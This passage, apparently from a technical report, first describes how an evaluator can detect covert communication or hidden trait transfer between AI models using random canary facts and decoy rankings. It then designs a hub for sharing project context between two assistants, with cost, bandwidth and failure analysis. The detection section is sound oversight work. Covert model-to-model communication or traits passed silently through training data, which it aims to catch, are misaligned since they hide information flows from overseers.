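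Some agreement is also due to chance. If two copies independently choose answer i with probability pᵢ, they agree with probability Σ pᵢ². For three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46%. An evaluator who sees the copies agree half the time would have almost no reason to suspect contact.

### A test with a random fact

A random fact created today can't be in older training data or in a common ancestor. An evaluator can use one to separate common origin from communication:

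1. Write 100 catalogue entries for invented objects, identical except for the object's name and a random eight-digit code.
2. Choose one entry at random and give it only to A. Keep the other 99 secret as decoys.
3. Turn off B's web search, and check that nobody has given B the entry by another route.
4. Ask B for the code of the chosen object. A blind guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right.
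5. Repeat the question after B's operator releases a new version.

If B can state the code while its weights are unchanged, the information came through a message, a shared store or some other live connection. If only the new version can state it, the information probably came through training.

B may have learned a trace of the code without being able to recite it. If its operator provides probabilities, the evaluator can compare how likely B finds each of the 100 entries. With m decoys, of which h score at least as high as the real entry, the chance of a result this good without any transfer is

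p = (1 + h) / (1 + m)

If the real entry ranks above all 99 decoys, p is 0.01. The evaluator should run the same comparison on the old version of B, where the real entry should rank no higher than expected by chance.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because a filter may have removed the entry before training. The test would also miss a trait like the love of cats. To detect such a trait, the evaluator needs a second student that differs only in its teacher. Dubiński and colleagues did this with a teacher they had trained to count letters. Its student, trained only on answers to unrelated questions, counted correctly 44.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a student given the same questions but taught by the same teacher without the letter-counting training.

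## Storage, bandwidth and cost of a complete system

Training is too slow to meet the museum's deadline, and neither company's public API accepts a KV cache from outside. A system that connects A and B every day would therefore have to send text between them.

Much of the design already exists for other kinds of data. *Data Transfer Project* (Willard, Chavez and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's plan for moving photos, contacts and email directly between companies. Each company writes adapters that translate between its own format and a common one. Google, Apple and Facebook now offer direct transfers of some content, according to DTI's *Data Transfer Project*. For AI services, DTI's *AI & Data Portability* describes a common format, the AI Conversation Schema, which covers messages, context and metadata.

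### One record, eight components

The design for the museum adds a hub, a server that belongs to neither platform. The museum could run it or rent it.

| Component | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Export adapter | Platform A | Converts A's stored text to the common format |
| Permission service | The hub, alongside each platform's own login server | Checks what the user has allowed |
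| Filter | Platform A | Removes fields that aren't on the permitted list |
| Message queue | The hub | Holds each item until the receiver confirms it |
| Shared store | The hub | Keeps the current version of each record |
| Index | The hub | Finds records by meaning |
| Import adapter | Platform B | Converts records to a form B's software can use |
| Audit log | The hub and both platforms | Records each step |

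If B also writes to the store, each platform needs both adapters and a filter.

Suppose the user tells A on 2 March that the deadline has moved to 21 March.

1. A saves the new date, and its export adapter turns the change into version 2 of the record `catalogue-deadline`.
2. The adapter asks the permission service whether the catalogue project may go to the hub.
3. The filter removes everything B doesn't need.
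4. The adapter places the record in the queue. A keeps its own copy until the queue confirms receipt.
5. The store replaces version 1 with version 2, and the index computes a new embedding.
6. The queue sends B a short notice with the record's ID and version. B's import adapter fetches the record with B's own credential, so the permission service checks B's access too.
7. The user asks B about the schedule, and B's software puts the new date into the context.

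Each component also adds an entry to the audit log. The notice in step 6 leaves out the text so that no copy remains in B's queue if the user deletes the record before B fetches it.

The export adapter has to connect to wherever A's data is stored, and the model's operator may not be the one storing it. DTI's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model. If the museum used one company's harness with another company's model, the harness would probably hold the project notes, and the harness's maker would have to supply the adapter.

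*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed log format that works across vendors and can include messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. The museum's log should leave out the message text, because a full transcript would be another copy to delete. IDs, versions, times and the result of each permission check are enough to trace the deadline.

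The shared store also gives up two protections in the Data Transfer Project (Willard et al.), which encrypts each transfer with a temporary key that the host's administrators can't access, then destroys the key and tries to cancel the access tokens when the transfer ends. A hub that searches by meaning needs the unencrypted text to compute embeddings, and A and B need permission that stays in force because they exchange updates continuously.

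### How much data it carries

The museum's one record is too small to show what a large service would need, so the volumes below are calculated for an assumed service with 1 million users who each have 10 conversations a day, at 8,192 tokens per conversation and 4 bytes per token. The hub splits each conversation into 16 passages of 512 tokens and computes an embedding of 1,024 four-byte numbers for each passage. The calculations leave out field names, encryption and repeated deliveries.

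| What the system carries or stores | Per conversation | Per day | Average rate if sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of 512 tokens | 2 KiB | 20 GB | 1.9 Mbit/s |
| Full text | 32 KiB | 328 GB | 30 Mbit/s |
| 16 embeddings | 64 KiB | 655 GB | 61 Mbit/s |
| Qwen3-14B KV cache | 1.25 GiB | 13.4 PB | 1.2 Tbit/s |

A fast home connection could carry the text of all 10 million conversations. With a hub, the text travels twice, from A to the hub and from the hub to B, so total traffic is about 60 Mbit/s if B fetches everything. The embeddings take up twice as much space as the text, but they stay on the hub.

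The index would hold 4.8 billion embeddings after 30 days. A search for one user only has to cover her own 4,800, which makes it quick and keeps other people's records out of her results.

Traffic will vary over the day. If the busiest hour has 15% of the day's conversations, its rate is 0.15 × 24 = 3.6 times the average. The text then needs about 109 Mbit/s in each direction, and the hub receives 417 conversations a second instead of the average 116.

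The peak matters much more for the model servers. Qu and colleagues measured about 0.4 seconds for Qwen3-32B to read 8,000 tokens on four GPUs. If each group of four GPUs reads one conversation at a time, B needs about 46 groups for the average load and 167 for the peak, not counting the work of writing answers. Real servers process several requests together, so these figures are rough.

### What reading costs

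The 10 million conversations contain about 82 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens, so reading all of them once costs about $164,000 a day. Reading a 512-token summary of each conversation instead costs about $10,000.

The price depends heavily on the model:

| Model that reads | Price per million input tokens | Full text, per day | Summaries, per day |
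|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $8,200 | $510 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $164,000 | $10,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $328,000 | $20,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $655,000 | $41,000 |

Haiku's price applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and is five times as high above that.

These figures cover only one request for each conversation. If B needs the text for ten requests in a row, Sonnet would cost about $1.6 million a day without caching. With caching, the first request costs 1.25 times the normal price and each later one costs 0.05 times the normal price, so the total falls to about $279,000 a day.

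The $10,000 for summaries also excludes the cost of producing them. A model has to read each conversation to summarise it, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. The next table adds this cost, with Sonnet reading the finished summaries in each case.

| How A produces the summaries | Reading the conversations | Writing the summaries | Total, with B's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
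| Sonnet, at the normal price | $164,000 | $51,000 | $225,000 |
| Sonnet, while the conversation is still cached | $8,200 | $51,000 | $70,000 |
| Haiku, at the normal price | $8,200 | $2,600 | $21,000 |
| Haiku, in batches at half price | $4,100 | $1,300 | $16,000 |

If Sonnet writes the summaries at the normal price and B reads each one only once, the summaries cost more than sending the full text. They start to save money when B reads each one twice. Summaries written by Haiku are worthwhile from the first read, as long as they are good enough.

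A summary of this length has one token for every sixteen in the original. The choice of model to write it matters, since one small model in Goyal and Ray's tests left out much more of the necessary evidence than the other. For the museum, a summary might keep the deadline and the ban on scanning but drop the reason for the ban.

Sending the full text doesn't remove every difference either. DTI's *future of AI portability* (2025) warns that another model may draw different inferences from the same data.

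A sensible compromise is to send the summary with a link to the full conversation in the store. If B has to open the full text for one conversation in ten, having Sonnet read those conversations adds about $16,000 to the $10,000 for summaries. B could instead use the index to fetch a single passage, which is as long as a summary. Using a tool adds about $5,700 over 10 million requests, because Anthropic adds 286 tokens of instructions to each Sonnet 5.5 request that includes tools.

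### What storage and transfer cost

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage at $0.000027397 per GiB per hour, or about two cents per GiB per month. The table shows the daily cost once the store reaches its retention limit.

| Retention | Text | Embeddings | Cost per day | Cost per day in two regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9.8 TB | 20 TB | $18 | $36 |
| 1 year | 120 TB | 239 TB | $220 | $440 |

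Even a year of text and embeddings in two regions costs less than 0.3% of what Sonnet charges to read one day's conversations.

The table leaves out cloud companies' charges for individual reads and writes, and the cost of the faster storage that a fast index needs. At Google Cloud's price for Rapid Cache, which is 4.5 times the standard price, storing 30 days of embeddings would cost $54 a day. Prices may also rise. The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites* quotes an economist who thinks the memory shortage lets cloud companies pass higher costs on to customers. But storage would have to become hundreds of times more expensive to cost as much as reading with Sonnet.

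The second region is optional. Amazon's S3 already keeps data in three physically separate data centres, according to How-To Geek's *AWS S3 pricing explained*, and a copy in another region doubles the storage bill. The museum would need the second copy mainly to keep working if a whole region failed, and it would have to make every deletion in both regions.

Storage is so cheap that the hub's operator has little financial reason to delete anything, so the operator needs a fixed rule, such as deleting conversations after 30 days and each record on its expiry date. The operator can keep the audit log longer. If each conversation produces six entries of 500 bytes, the log grows by 30 GB a day, and storing a full year of it costs about $7 a day.

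Network charges are small for text. Google Cloud's *Network Service Tiers pricing* lists 200 GiB a month free and then $0.085 per GiB up to 10,240 GiB. A month of text comes to about 9,200 GiB, so sending it costs about $25 a day. Sending it on from the hub to B costs a similar amount. Google Cloud doesn't charge for incoming data.

A day of KV caches comes to 12.5 million GiB, and sending them would cost about $560,000 even at the lowest listed price of $0.045 per GiB. That is more than three times the price of having Sonnet read the same conversations as text. A customer that large would negotiate a lower price, but the expense is why caches should stay inside one data centre.

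### How long B waits

Most of the delay comes from waiting, not moving data. If A's export adapter checks for changes once a minute, the new deadline waits an average of 30 seconds to be exported. Saving and retrieving the record adds very little, as in Munirathinam's test. Qu and colleagues' model took about 60 milliseconds to read 256 tokens, and the deadline record is shorter than that.

Writing a 512-token summary adds about 10 seconds at an assumed 50 tokens per second, and batch processing takes longer. It therefore makes sense to send short facts such as deadlines straight away and summarise conversations later.

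Willard and colleagues suggest notifying both of the user's accounts before a transfer begins and waiting long enough for her to cancel it. This would be annoying for every small update, but the hub could do it when somebody first connects the two accounts, since an intruder would cause the most damage then.

### A hub or direct connections

With a common format, each platform needs one adapter for both export and import. Without a common format, each pair of platforms that exchanges information needs its own link, so n platforms need up to n(n − 1)/2 links.

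| Platforms | Adapters with a common format | Direct links without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 |

An eleventh platform would need one new adapter, compared with ten new links. In practice, the numbers in both columns are higher because an adapter in the Data Transfer Project handles only one type of data, according to Meta's *Glossary terms*. Conversations, saved memories and files would each need a separate adapter.

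If only A and B are involved, a direct link is less work. Google's chat import already works roughly this way and supports export files from ChatGPT and Claude.

The reduction in code comes from the common format, not the central server, so platforms can send data directly to each other and still need less code. In the distributed version of the Data Transfer Project, each large company runs the transfer software itself, and no third party handles the data. In an example from Willard and colleagues, only three of five companies (Google, Microsoft and Twitter) run the software. The other two can exchange data with those three but not with each other.

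With a central host, a small company has to maintain only an adapter. A host can also reduce the number of agreements. For ten platforms, it needs ten API keys, one from each, whereas direct connections could require an agreement for each of the 45 pairs.

Everybody has to trust the host. Willard and colleagues warn that the host could change the software to read users' data, that attackers would target it, and that somebody has to pay for it. Users could run the software themselves, but Willard and colleagues expect most people to find this too difficult. A permanent store increases the risk, since an attacker could find months of conversations instead of only the transfers in progress.

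The choice depends on whether users want to move their data once or keep two assistants up to date. For a single move, direct transfer in a common format avoids an extra copy. The museum wants both assistants to stay current on the deadline for weeks, so a shared store is more useful, and running it on the museum's own server would avoid giving the data to another company.

A common format can carry only what somebody has defined, and Willard and colleagues acknowledge that it won't necessarily solve the problem of one service having a feature that another lacks. If service A groups conversations into projects and service B doesn't, the import adapter has to put the project's name somewhere else or lose it.

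### When something fails

#### A platform is offline

If B goes offline for two hours, about 833,000 notices build up in its queue at the average rate. The queue should retry after 1 second, then 2, then 4 and so on, up to a limit such as five minutes. Small random differences in the waiting times prevent all the retries from arriving at once.

When B returns, it has to process the backlog while new notices keep arriving. If the backlog is Q, B can import C conversations per second and λ new ones arrive per second, the time to catch up is

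t = Q / (C − λ)

If B can import 200 notices a second while 116 arrive, it catches up in about 2.75 hours. At 120 imports a second, it takes more than two days. B therefore needs substantial spare capacity, and the queue has to keep unread notices for several days.

B should confirm each record separately so that an interrupted transfer can resume where it stopped. By contrast, if an upload to Google's chat import is interrupted, some chats may arrive incomplete, and the user has to delete the import and start again.

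If the hub is offline, A's adapter keeps the changes and sends them later. B can still answer from what it has already imported, but it should tell the user when it last received an update.

#### The same record arrives twice

B may import a record and then lose its connection before the confirmation reaches the queue. The queue can't distinguish this from a failed delivery, so it sends the notice again. If this happened to one delivery in a thousand, B would receive 10,000 duplicates a day.

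The version number makes most of them harmless. B's import adapter can save the new deadline with this command:

```sql
UPDATE imported
SET content = 'All cards must be in the database by 21 March 2027.',
    version = 2
WHERE id = 'catalogue-deadline' AND version < 2;
```

The first delivery changes version 1 to version 2, and the second changes nothing. The same check stops a delayed copy of version 1 from restoring the old date. For a record that B has never imported, a rule that each ID may appear only once has the same effect.

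Carrying out an instruction such as "add 200 to the number of typed cards" twice would add 400, so each instruction should have its own ID, and B should save that ID in the same step as the new total. If an ID is 16 bytes and the queue retries for a week, B has to store about 1.1 GB of IDs. A's adapter also has to reuse the original ID when it retries, or B will treat the duplicate as a new instruction.

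#### The format changes

Suppose A's operator renames the field `content` to `text` in its export. An import adapter that doesn't check for missing fields would save an empty record as version 3 and erase the correct deadline without reporting an error.

To prevent this, each record should include its format version, and the adapter should reject any record that has an unrecognised version or lacks a required field. The hub can put rejected records in a separate queue and deliver them again once somebody updates the adapter. In the meantime, B keeps the last good version of each record.

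Operators can also give each other time to prepare. The 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires at least 12 months' notice before a feature is removed. The same revision still contains breaking changes, some as small as changing the error code for a missing resource from −32002 to −32602. An adapter that recognises only the old code might treat a deleted record as a temporary fault and keep requesting it.

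Some mistakes pass every format check. Willard and colleagues therefore suggest that hosts keep test accounts and regularly move known data in and out of each service. The museum's hub could send an invented deadline from A to B every night and compare the date that arrives with the one it sent.
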